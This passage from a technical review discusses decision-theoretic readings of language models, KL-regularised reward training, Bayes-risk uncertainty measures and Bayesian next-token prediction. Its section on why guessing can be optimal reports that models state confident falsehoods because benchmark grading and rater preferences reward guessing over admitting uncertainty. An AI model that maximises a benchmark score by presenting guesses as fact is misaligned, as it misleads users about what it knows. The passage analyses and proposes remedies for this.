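In the Australian example, naming Canberra has an expected utility of 0.60 and naming Sydney 0.40. An agent choosing between the two cities would name Canberra 55% of the time at τ = 1 and 88% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the probability of naming Canberra approaches 100%.

Language models compute their token probabilities with a formula of the same form, using scores from the network in place of U(y)/τ. Any distribution that gives every output some probability fits this formula if the utility of each output is defined as τ times the logarithm of its probability, so the fit isn't evidence that language models are near-optimal agents of this kind. Yamin and colleagues avoid a similar problem by requiring the utility to depend only on the action and the state of the world, not on what the agent has observed. For a language model, the utility could then depend on the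 output and the correct response, but couldn't change with the prompt.

With this restriction, plain sampling does not match the entropy formula. If τ is about 0.49, an agent that follows the formula and is 60% confident in Canberra names it 60% of the time, just as a sampler would. At 99% confidence, the agent names Canberra only 88% of the time, while a sampler names it 99% of the time.

Plain sampling is optimal under a different penalty, half the sum of the squared probabilities, ½ Σ q(y)². An agent with this penalty does best by naming each city with the probability it assigns to that city being correct. The penalty represents a particular preference for randomness, and whether that preference is desirable depends on the task. Variety helps someone who asks for ten story ideas, but not someone who asks for the capital of Australia. Yamin and colleagues mention another interpretation,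 in which the choices appear random because an observer can't see everything that influences the agent's preferences. Under either interpretation, the weaker reading predicts only that better outputs are more likely, not that a model produces the best one.

### What reward training optimises

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a separate model trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. For mathematics, the reward can depend only on whether the final answer is right.

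The descriptive reading is most plausible for models trained on reward. Suppose a network cannot tell 100 questions apart, and answer A is right for 70 of them and answer B for the other 30. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, always answering A gives the highest average reward. A network trained to do this would maximise expected utility on these questions without calculating expected utility when it answers.

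However, a model that perfectly maximises reward alone puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and cite experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue where maximising reward made outputs less fluent and less varied. Even with a perfect reward function, such a model would tell only the best story, and people want a model that can tell others too.

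A widely used remedy is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original distribution p. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p),

where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of what the optimum is. Define a new distribution

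p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest when q equals p*. The best new policy is therefore the old one, with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues use the same formula when they adjust a model's probabilities during generation. If p gives every output the same probability, the result is the entropy formula again, with β in place of τ.

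Suppose the original model gives probability 0.7 to one answer, which earns a reward of 0, and 0.3 to another, which earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, the weight of the second answer becomes 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82, compared with 0.7 for the first, so its probability rises to about 0.54. With β = 0.25, its weight becomes 0.3 × e⁴ ≈ 16.4 and its probability about 0.96. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore give the unrewarded answer about 46% of the time with β = 1 and about 4% with β = 0.25. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and an answer with zero probability under the original model still has zero probability after training.

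Actual training only approximates this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in RLHF experiments, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model.

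### Reward as evidence

The formula for p* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret reward training as Bayesian inference, in which the original model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the trained model approximates the posterior. In the example with β = 0.25, the reward has the same effect as an observation that is about 55 times more likely if the second answer is true.

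This interpretation explains why the objective includes a KL penalty, which might otherwise seem ad hoc. It also distinguishes two ways training can go wrong, since developers might choose the wrong target distribution or the network might fail to approximate the right one. Korbak and colleagues also use it to connect training with filtering. A system that discards every response containing a swear word and samples again is drawing from the original distribution, conditional on there being no swear words.

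They also argue that the method succeeds because of the KL penalty, not because it maximises reward. Without the penalty, outputs degenerate. Generative distributional control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, achieves comparable results by minimising a different KL divergence. This is a reasonable argument for treating a trained model as a distribution to sample from instead of a device for finding the single best output. It is also a reason to doubt the descriptive reading.

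The Bayesian interpretation is limited because a reward is not evidence about the world. In Korbak and colleagues' account, the "evidence" is the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward. By contrast, when the coin that might have two heads lands heads, the probability of two heads rises because that hypothesis made heads more likely. If human raters happen to prefer the answer "Sydney", reward training makes "Sydney" more probable although nobody has learned anything about Australia. Developers also choose the strength of the update by setting β. They could take the trained model as the new starting point and train it again with the same reward, which would raise the odds of "Sydney" a second time, whereas a Bayesian would be wrong to count the same coin toss twice.

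After reward training, the model's distribution is partly a policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. Training can make it a better policy, because its outputs get better results, but a worse belief, because its probabilities match less closely how often things are true. This can happen even when the reward is simply whether the answer is correct. Suppose that, for the 100 questions that a network can't tell apart, the original model gives A and B their correct probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. These are also the average rewards for giving each answer. With β = 0.25, the formula raises the probability of A to about 0.92. Sampled answers are then right 67% of the time, up from 58%, but the forecast is worse because A is still right for only 70 of the 100 questions.

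The interpretive reading treats p_M as a belief, so under it the 0.92 would put the chance of A being wrong at 8% instead of 30%. Someone who knew the original probabilities, the reward and β could reverse the formula, but the trained probabilities alone are not enough. The effect also appears in practice. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards.

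### Why guessing can be optimal

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper traces such errors to both stages of training.

Pretraining teaches a model to match the distribution of its training text, and some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday could sensibly give each date a probability of 1/365, but it would nearly always be wrong if it sampled one of those dates and stated it. With the same beliefs, it would do better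 to say "I don't know".

Further training could teach this policy, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Any answer with some chance of being right has a positive expected score, so abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model's beliefs. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair response containing made-up claims.

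Their remedy is to subtract t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. A model that is right with probability c then has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Answering with confidence 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while answering with confidence 0.7 has an expected score of −0.2. In the Australian example, where the probability of Canberra is 0.60, the expected score for naming it is −0.6, so the expected-utility rule recommends "I don't know". Under right-or-wrong grading, the same rule and the same probabilities recommend "Canberra".

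A model can therefore state a falsehood confidently while maximising expected utility, if the utility is the benchmark's score and not the user's interests. Such a falsehood does not show that the model is maximising anything, since a system that samples from a poor distribution makes similar mistakes. Maximisation would be easier to test for if the confidence threshold, t, were stated. Kalai and colleagues call a model "behaviourally calibrated" if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t, and researchers could check this by varying t.

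Their argument shows which responses are optimal under a grading scheme, but not how much benchmark grading contributes to the falsehoods people see. Human feedback may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. If so, changing benchmarks would remove only some of the incentive to guess.

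Others doubt that any incentive could eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must err on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. This counts against the claim that hallucination is inevitable, although such a program would be much less useful than a chatbot.

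The remedy also requires the model to estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can do this reasonably well, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Kalai and colleagues also concede that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It does not account for how serious an error is or allow for a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn".

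### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with the *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, introduced by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that, at the benchmark's launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

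The current version of Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark is harder because the firm removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

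Training can change this behaviour without a comparable change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% between one leading model and the next, while accuracy rose only modestly. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing is largely a matter of policy.

The rate is an imperfect measure of bad guessing because it leaves out correct guesses. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 100 questions, answers them all and gets 80 right. Its hallucination rate is 100%, since it refused nothing, although answering was the right choice at any threshold below 0.8. The rate can also rise as a model learns more. If correct answers replace some of its refusals, the number of wrong answers stays the same but makes up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

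Scores that combine right and wrong answers are more informative, but they depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67 when each wrong answer subtracts one point, so it gets about 12% wrong, a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% correctly and gets between 4% and 5% wrong. The table shows approximate scores at different thresholds, assuming that each model would attempt the same questions regardless of the penalty.

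| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 67 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −29 | 17 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is clearly better for users who don't mind errors much, and Gemini 4 Carbon for users who need to avoid them. The two are about equal at t = 0.75. Neither model could give optimal answers to every user unless it adjusted them to each user's threshold.

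Benchmarks have begun to penalise guessing, but only slightly. In the October 2026 version of its overall index of model capabilities, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues had asked for a larger change, with explicit thresholds in the mainstream tests developers already compete on, such as programming tests.

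## Measuring uncertainty under the assumption

A system can abstain sensibly only if it has an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. Under the expected-utility assumption, Wang and Holmes use the Bayes risk, which is then the expected loss of the output the system chooses:

R = min over y′ of Σ p_M(y | prompt) × r(y′, y).

Here r is the loss, the sum runs over the possible correct responses y, and the minimum is over the candidate outputs y′.

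### Why wording drops out

An older measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the model's distribution. Researchers can estimate it by summing the next-token entropies along each sampled response and averaging the sums. In the Australian example, the entropy is about 1.6 bits and the Bayes risk is 0.40. If the model instead divides the 0.60 on Canberra equally among 60 phrasings, the entropy rises to about 4.5 bits, although the model is no less certain about the city. The Bayes risk is still 0.40, because all 60 phrasings agree and conflict only with "Sydney".

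In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed this problem by grouping responses that entail one another and computing the entropy over the groups. This "semantic entropy" is about 0.97 bits in both versions of the example. Wang and Holmes's framework includes measures of this kind. If the loss is 1 for a response with a different meaning and 0 otherwise, the Bayes risk is 1 minus the probability of the most probable group. If the system instead outputs a probability distribution over meanings and is scored by log loss, the Bayes risk is the semantic entropy.

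A more general loss helps when entailment is the wrong test. Suppose ten replies all name Canberra, but each adds a different fact about the city. Hardly any of them entails another, so semantic entropy is nearly as high as if they had named ten different cities. With a loss that checks only the city, the Bayes risk is 0. Entailment judgements also come from an imperfect model, which may match reply A with B and B with C but not A with C. Researchers then need an ad hoc rule to group the replies. Bayes risk needs no groups because it is computed directly from the pairwise scores.

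The Bayes risk can also reflect how far apart the answers are. In the example of the four years, it is 0.39 with credit for near misses. If the years were centuries apart, it would be 0.70, but the entropy would be the same.

### The measure depends on the candidates

If a system outputs one random sample, that sample is its only candidate. In the Australian example, the expected loss is 0.60 when the sample is "Sydney" and 0.40 when it is "Canberra", so the average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. This average is the probability that two random samples disagree, and it is higher than the Bayes risk of 0.40 for a system that always names Canberra. Wang and Holmes conclude that different ways of generating text need different measures of uncertainty.

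The loss calculation for a single output works regardless of how the system chose that output. The expected-utility assumption only determines which output's loss to report. The measure depends much more on using p_M as a forecast of the correct response.

*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* proves that, for questions with one correct answer, the Bayes risk is never higher than the average loss of a response sampled from the model. Sampled responses are therefore poor on average when the Bayes risk is high, but they aren't necessarily good when it is low. For example, a model that puts all its probability on "Sydney" has a Bayes risk of 0 even if that answer is wrong.

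### Calibration for a task

The usual definition of calibration compares the probability of each response with how often it is correct, within some group of prompts. This definition is too strict for free-form text. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and a chatbot always writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", it gives almost no probability to the reference wording, so it would count as badly calibrated despite always being right.

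Wang and Holmes instead compare utilities. For any candidate output, the scores it gets against responses drawn from the model should have the same distribution as its scores against real correct responses, on average within the group. One consequence is easy to test. Among prompts with Bayes risk s, the average loss the system actually incurs, f(s), should equal s. The generalised expected calibration error is the average gap,

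ECE = E|f(s) − s|.

Researchers sort prompts into bins by Bayes risk and compare the average Bayes risk in each bin with the average actual loss. Suppose 100 questions have a Bayes risk of 0.10 and an average actual loss of 0.25, while another 100 have a Bayes risk of 0.40 and an average actual loss of 0.35. The system is overconfident on the first hundred and underconfident on the second, and its calibration error is (0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.10.

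A well-calibrated uncertainty measure may still fail to separate good answers from bad ones. If every question has a Bayes risk of 0.3 and 30% of the answers are wrong, calibration is perfect, but the risks don't identify which answers to check. Halving every risk would spoil the calibration but preserve the ranking, which is all a system needs to discard its least certain answers.

### Question answering before and after instruction tuning

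In 2024, Wang and Holmes tested calibration on models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5. They took 1,000 questions from each of five datasets (CoQA, TriviaQA, NQOpen, SciQ and TruthfulQA) and removed trivia questions whose answers were out of date. For each question, they used a single random sample as the model's output and ten samples to estimate that output's expected loss. The utility was GPT-4o mini's rating of how consistent two answers were.

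Wang and Holmes examined whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, damages calibration. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues had found that it raised token-level calibration error by 0.1 to 0.2 on three datasets. When Wang and Holmes compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning, the task-specific calibration error rose much less, except on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Discarding uncertain answers worked about as well after tuning as before, or better. Tuning often improved the calibration of Google's Gemma 2 27B.

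Wang and Holmes infer that earlier work may have overestimated the damage. The change of measure is a plausible explanation, since tuning can alter a model's wording without altering its answers. But the 2023 study predates Llama 3.1, so some of the difference may come from using different models.

They also compared their sampling-based measure with two prompting methods, asking the model whether its answer is true and asking it for a numerical confidence. The sampling-based measure generally had the lowest calibration error, again except on TruthfulQA. All three could be overconfident when they indicated low uncertainty. The comparison somewhat favours the sampling-based measure, because only it used the utility function on which the calibration test was based.

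### Uncertainty that more examples would reduce

Someone deciding whether to look for more information needs to know how much of the uncertainty it could remove. This reducible part is epistemic uncertainty, and the remainder is aleatoric. Wang and Holmes estimate the epistemic part for in-context learning by having the model generate the missing examples itself:

1. Start with a prompt that contains n real examples and a query.
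2. Choose some further inputs, such as paraphrases of the query.
3. Have the model generate a response to each input in turn, adding every new example to the prompt before the next.
4. With all the generated examples in the prompt, calculate the expected loss of each candidate answer to the original query.
5. Repeat this with other sets of generated examples, and compare the best single answer for all the sets with the best answer for each set.

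If D is a set of generated examples and L(y′, D) is the expected loss of answer y′ with D in the prompt, the measure is

EU = min over y′ of E_D[L(y′, D)] − E_D[min over y′ of L(y′, D)].

Suppose a prompt asks a model to write out dates in words, but its examples don't show whether the day or the month comes first. For the query "05/04", the model gives probability 0.60 to "5 April" and 0.40 to "4 May". If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the Bayes risk is 0.40. Now suppose the model first completes a further input, "03/07", and its completion is added to the prompt. It writes "3 July" 60% of the time, and "5 April" then has probability 0.90. It writes "7 March" the other 40% of the time, and "4 May" then has probability 0.85. The average loss of the best answer is now 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The epistemic uncertainty is the reduction in risk, 0.40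 − 0.12 = 0.28, and the other 0.12 is the risk that remains after the further completion.

If a well-behaved model had been asked to guess a fair coin toss, the tosses it generated would leave its forecast at one half. The Bayes risk would be 0.50 and the epistemic uncertainty 0.

### Which steps need a Bayesian model

Anyone can carry out this procedure with any language model, Bayesian or not. Either way, the result is never negative, because choosing the best answer separately for each set can't be worse than choosing one answer for all of them.

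The result can be interpreted as a fall from the *current* Bayes risk only if the model's forecast stays the same on average when it adds its own examples, as a Bayesian forecast would. The date example meets this condition, since 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. If "5 April" instead had probability 0.45 after "7 March", the average forecast would drift up to 0.72, and the best single answer would have an expected loss of 0.28 instead of 0.40. The measure would be 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04, although the expected loss would have fallen by 0.16, from 0.40 to 0.24. Most of that fall would come from the drift rather than from information about the format in the generated examples.

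On the strongest interpretation, the measure equals the loss that full knowledge of the task would remove. Wang and Holmes prove this for unlimited generated examples, assuming that the model's forecasts match those of a Bayesian who treats the examples as independent once the task is known, and that enough examples would reveal everything about the task that matters for the query. Under the same Bayesian model, a finite number of generated examples gives a lower bound on that loss. Because of their experiments with Falck, Wang and Holmes rely on this interpretation only when few examples are generated.

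Wang and Holmes also justify their measure without relying on Bayesian inference. Other researchers had proposed asking a model the same question twice, with the first answer visible the second time. If the remaining uncertainty is irreducible, as with a coin toss, the second answer should be independent of the first. If the model lacks a fixed fact, the second answer should repeat the first. Wang and Holmes's measure gives the right result in both extreme cases. However, a model that tends to copy text from its prompt would also repeat its first answer, which could make a coin toss look like missing knowledge.

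### Which translations get more examples

Wang and Holmes tested the measure on translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish, with 500 sentences for each language. A basic system had 4 example translations in its prompt, and a second system, which used more compute, had 128, including 124 chosen for their similarity to the sentence being translated. The task was to decide which sentences should get the longer prompt. The utility was the character-overlap score chrF.

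For each sentence, they generated five sets of four further examples and sampled eight translations after each set. They then ranked the sentences by epistemic uncertainty and measured how average translation quality rose as more sentences got the longer prompt. The area under the resulting curve measures how good the ranking was.

With the two GPT models, ranking sentences by epistemic uncertainty was significantly better than choosing them at random. Ranking by total uncertainty (the ordinary Bayes risk) was not always better than random. This makes sense because a sentence with many equally good translations has a high Bayes risk under chrF however many examples the model sees. The table shows the median advantage of epistemic over total uncertainty in area under the curve. The brackets give the interquartile range from resampling the test sentences. The calibration errors are for the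 basic system, averaged over both languages.

| Model | Calibration error | Advantage, Tamil | Advantage, Kurdish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.083 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.104 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.303 | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |

Both rankings beat random choice by a smaller margin with Gemini 1.5 Pro than with the other models, and Wang and Holmes suggest that its poor calibration may be the reason. Three models are too few to establish this, but the theory predicts it, since the whole procedure relies on the model's probabilities.

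The experiment shows that the measure can find sentences that benefit from more examples, but not that it saves computation. With these settings, each sentence needs 25 different prompts containing about 150 examples in total, which is more than in the single long prompt the method might avoid. The method makes more sense when real examples are expensive, for instance because a person has to write them.

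### Combining agreement with probability

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply the expected loss of an output by a measure of how improbable the output itself is:

U(y) = u(y) × average of (1 − s(y, y′)) over samples y′,

where s is the similarity of two responses and u(y) can be 1 − p_M(y | prompt) or −log p_M(y | prompt).

They tested it on question answering, translation and summarisation, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system discards up to half of its answers, starting with the most uncertain. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

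| Measure | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
| Probability of the output | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Expected loss of the output | 0.437 | 0.421 | 0.024 |
| CoCoA (using probability) | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

Expected loss alone was only slightly better than the output's probability on the first two tasks, and almost useless for summaries. CoCoA, which combines the two measures, beat each of them on all three tasks with all three models. Vashurin and colleagues also tried averaging the disagreement among all the samples, but this worked less well than comparing the samples with the output being evaluated. This supports Wang and Holmes's advice to match the measure to the output.

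CoCoA's success is weaker support for the decision theory behind it. The formula is a Bayes risk only if the loss from an output depends on the probability the model assigns to it, and users don't care about that probability. The formula also makes the score depend on wording again. In the Australian example, with exact agreement on the city as the similarity, "Canberra" scores 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26 and "It's Canberra" scores 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, although they are the same answer. CoCoA is better understood as a useful combination of two imperfect signals.

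Sampling also makes the method slow. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may require too much computation where speed is critical. Vashurin and colleagues reduce the computation by training a small network to predict the disagreement from the model's internal activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version scored 0.449, 0.502 and 0.358 on the three tasks, nearly as well as the full method.

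### Using the structure of the answer

*Systematic Evaluation* calls CoCoA a "strong upper bound" on what methods of this kind can achieve, but *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) reports better results from plain Bayes risk with a loss suited to the task. The latter paper uses the sets of answers described earlier and other structures, such as graphs of the relations stated in a summary. The table gives prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 30B.

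| Measure | Several answers (errors) | One answer (accuracy) | Translation (COMET) | Summary (errors in relations) | Summary (F1 for relations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 0.743 | 0.513 | 0.312 | 0.667 | 0.260 |
| CoCoA | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.285 | 0.299 | 0.404 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.648 | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.225 | 0.344 |
| Probability of the output | 0.549 | 0.521 | 0.190 | 0.271 | 0.300 |

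Across four models, Bayes risk ranked best on four of the five structures tested. It had no clear advantage on trivia questions with one answer, where even the output's probability did slightly better with this model. On summaries, its ranking depended heavily on the loss used in the test. Bayes risk was far ahead when the test counted errors in relations, the loss it used, but came last of these four measures when the test used F1, which balances missing relations against wrong ones.

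The same work handles questions without a single correct answer by asking the model for probabilities. If the model gives an 80% chance of sun tomorrow in every sample, the Bayes risk is 0 because the samples agree, even though the weather is uncertain. If the forecasts differ between samples, the risk is positive.

### When the samples agree on a wrong answer

All these sampling-based measures rely on the assumption that agreement among responses indicates confidence. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) formalise and examine this assumption in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) point out that random samples of short answers are often duplicates and that the resulting estimates vary from run to run, so they use beam search to generate responses instead.

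Better sampling can't help if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Wang and Holmes's epistemic measure can fail here too, because the model's generated examples may repeat the error. *Uncovering Confident Failures* proposes comparing several models of similar size and treating uncertainty as epistemic when responses agree more within each model than between models. Daheim and colleagues find that their average over several versions of a model also helps decide when to abstain. Both approaches can expose an error that only one of the models makes.

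Another option is to check the probabilities against real answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled data to choose a threshold, then returns a set of plausible answers, such as the scores a paper might receive in peer review. If the new cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, the set contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time, for example, however poor the model's probabilities are. Poor probabilities tend to make the sets larger and less informative. When reviewers disagree and no single score is correct, a 90% guarantee weakens to 80%.

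## Why next-token training favours Bayesian prediction

Nearly all of these uncertainty measures rely on the model's own probabilities. We would have a reason to trust those probabilities if large models approximated Bayesian inference, and there is some mathematical support for the idea that they do. Developers pretrain language models to minimise log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Under certain conditions, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is exactly a Bayesian one.

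### The predictor with the lowest expected loss

Suppose someone generates each training sequence in two steps. They draw a source θ from a prior π, and then draw the tokens from that source's distribution, P_θ. A source could be a coin with a particular bias or a particular kind of document. The predictor sees the tokens but never θ. Averaged over the sources, the probability of a text x is

B(x) = Σ π(θ) P_θ(x).

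(The sum becomes an integral if there is a continuous range of sources.) The probability that token b comes next after x is therefore

B(b | x) = B(xb) / B(x) = Σ π(θ | x) P_θ(b | x),

where π(θ | x) = π(θ) P_θ(x) / B(x) is the posterior probability of the source. The forecast B(b | x) is the posterior predictive.

Now consider any other predictor, Q. Among all the sequences that begin with x, the next token is b in a fraction B(b | x) of cases. The expected log loss of Q on the next token is therefore

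−Σ B(b | x) log Q(b | x) = −Σ B(b | x) log B(b | x) + KL(B‖Q),

where the last term is the KL divergence between the two forecasts. The first term on the right is the same for every predictor, and the second is zero only if Q makes the same forecast as B. Adding up over all positions in the sequence gives

expected loss of Q − expected loss of B = Σ E[KL(B‖Q)],

where the sum runs over positions and E averages over the texts that could come before each one. The posterior predictive is therefore the unique best predictor, and the extra loss of any other predictor is its accumulated KL divergence from the posterior predictive. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use this identity to measure how far a trained network is from the Bayesian answer. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is in bits.

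The training procedure doesn't mention hypotheses or priors. The prior in this result is simply how often each source occurs in the training data.

### Ten flips of a coin

Suppose a coin has landed heads 8 times in 10 flips. If every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75, compared with a raw frequency of 0.80.

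Suppose instead that the bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. Each head is four times as likely under 0.8, and each tail is four times as likely under 0.2. With six more heads than tails, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1, so the forecast is just under 0.80. The table shows the forecasts for other results.

| Heads in ten flips | Raw frequency | Uniform prior | Only 0.2 and 0.8 possible |
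|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.7999 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The two Bayesian forecasts differ most after six heads. Using the wrong prior then adds about 0.1 bits to the expected log loss on the next flip, whichever of the two priors is right. Predicting with the raw frequency is riskier, because after ten heads it gives tails a probability of zero. If tails then comes up, which has a probability of one in twelve under the uniform prior, the log loss is infinite.

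The forecast that minimises expected log loss depends on the distribution of the training data. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten flips. A network trained on coins whose probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers, should give heads a probability of 0.76 on the next flip. A network trained on coins with biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1 should give 0.58. Feder and Urbanke trained small transformers on each of these priors, and each network closely followed the Bayesian forecasts for its own prior.

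### What the result requires

A trained network will match the posterior predictive distribution if it has enough capacity to represent that distribution, enough varied training data, and an optimiser that finds the right weights. For its predictions to be the best possible on new data, that data must also come from the same prior as the training data.

Capacity is the easiest of these to provide. To predict coin flips, a model only has to count heads and tails and convert the counts into a forecast. Feder and Urbanke explain that attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier tokens, can do the counting, while the rest of the network learns the conversion. Sequences with less obvious structure require more layers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* states the general result only in the limit of infinite capacity and data.

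The training data must be varied because the network learns its prior from them. Suppose a developer picks two coins at random from a large collection, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. If every training sequence comes from one of these coins, the network with the lowest loss will behave as if no other coins exist. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) cites experiments by Allan Raventós and colleagues which indicate that the diversity of training tasks determines which prior a network follows. The number of sequences also matters, because the derivation concerns *expected* loss on fresh sequences. High capacity can be harmful when there are too few, since a large network can get a lower loss than the Bayesian predictor on a small training set by memorising it.

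Successful optimisation is a separate requirement, since the derivation identifies the best predictor but doesn't show that training will reach it.

If the test data come from a different prior, the posterior predictive may no longer be the best forecast. Suppose the network trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 is given flips of a fair coin. It will forecast nearly 0.8 when heads are well ahead and nearly 0.2 when tails are. It then loses about 0.32 bits per flip compared with a forecast of 0.5, and more flips don't help. Forecasting with the raw frequency of heads would soon do better, although that method isn't Bayesian. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference, meaning that the network learns a compute-intensive calculation once, during pretraining, and then reuses it. The network also reuses the assumptions of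 its training data.

The extra loss in the derivation is also an average over training texts. If one in a million of those texts is a certain kind of prompt, an error of one bit on such prompts adds only a millionth of a bit to the average. Training therefore hardly penalises un-Bayesian forecasts in unusual situations, and a low average loss is weak evidence that a network's forecasts in those situations are Bayesian.

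High capacity makes it likely that some setting of the weights would give nearly Bayesian forecasts, but not that training finds those weights or that the prior suits the prompts people write. The derivation also covers only pretraining, and later training on reward changes the model's probabilities for other reasons.

### Xie and colleagues on hidden concepts

Wang and Holmes cite three works to support the Bayesian claim. In one, Xie and colleagues assume that the model is perfectly trained and therefore Bayesian. They treat the hidden concept behind each document as a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random from token to token and determines which tokens are likely.

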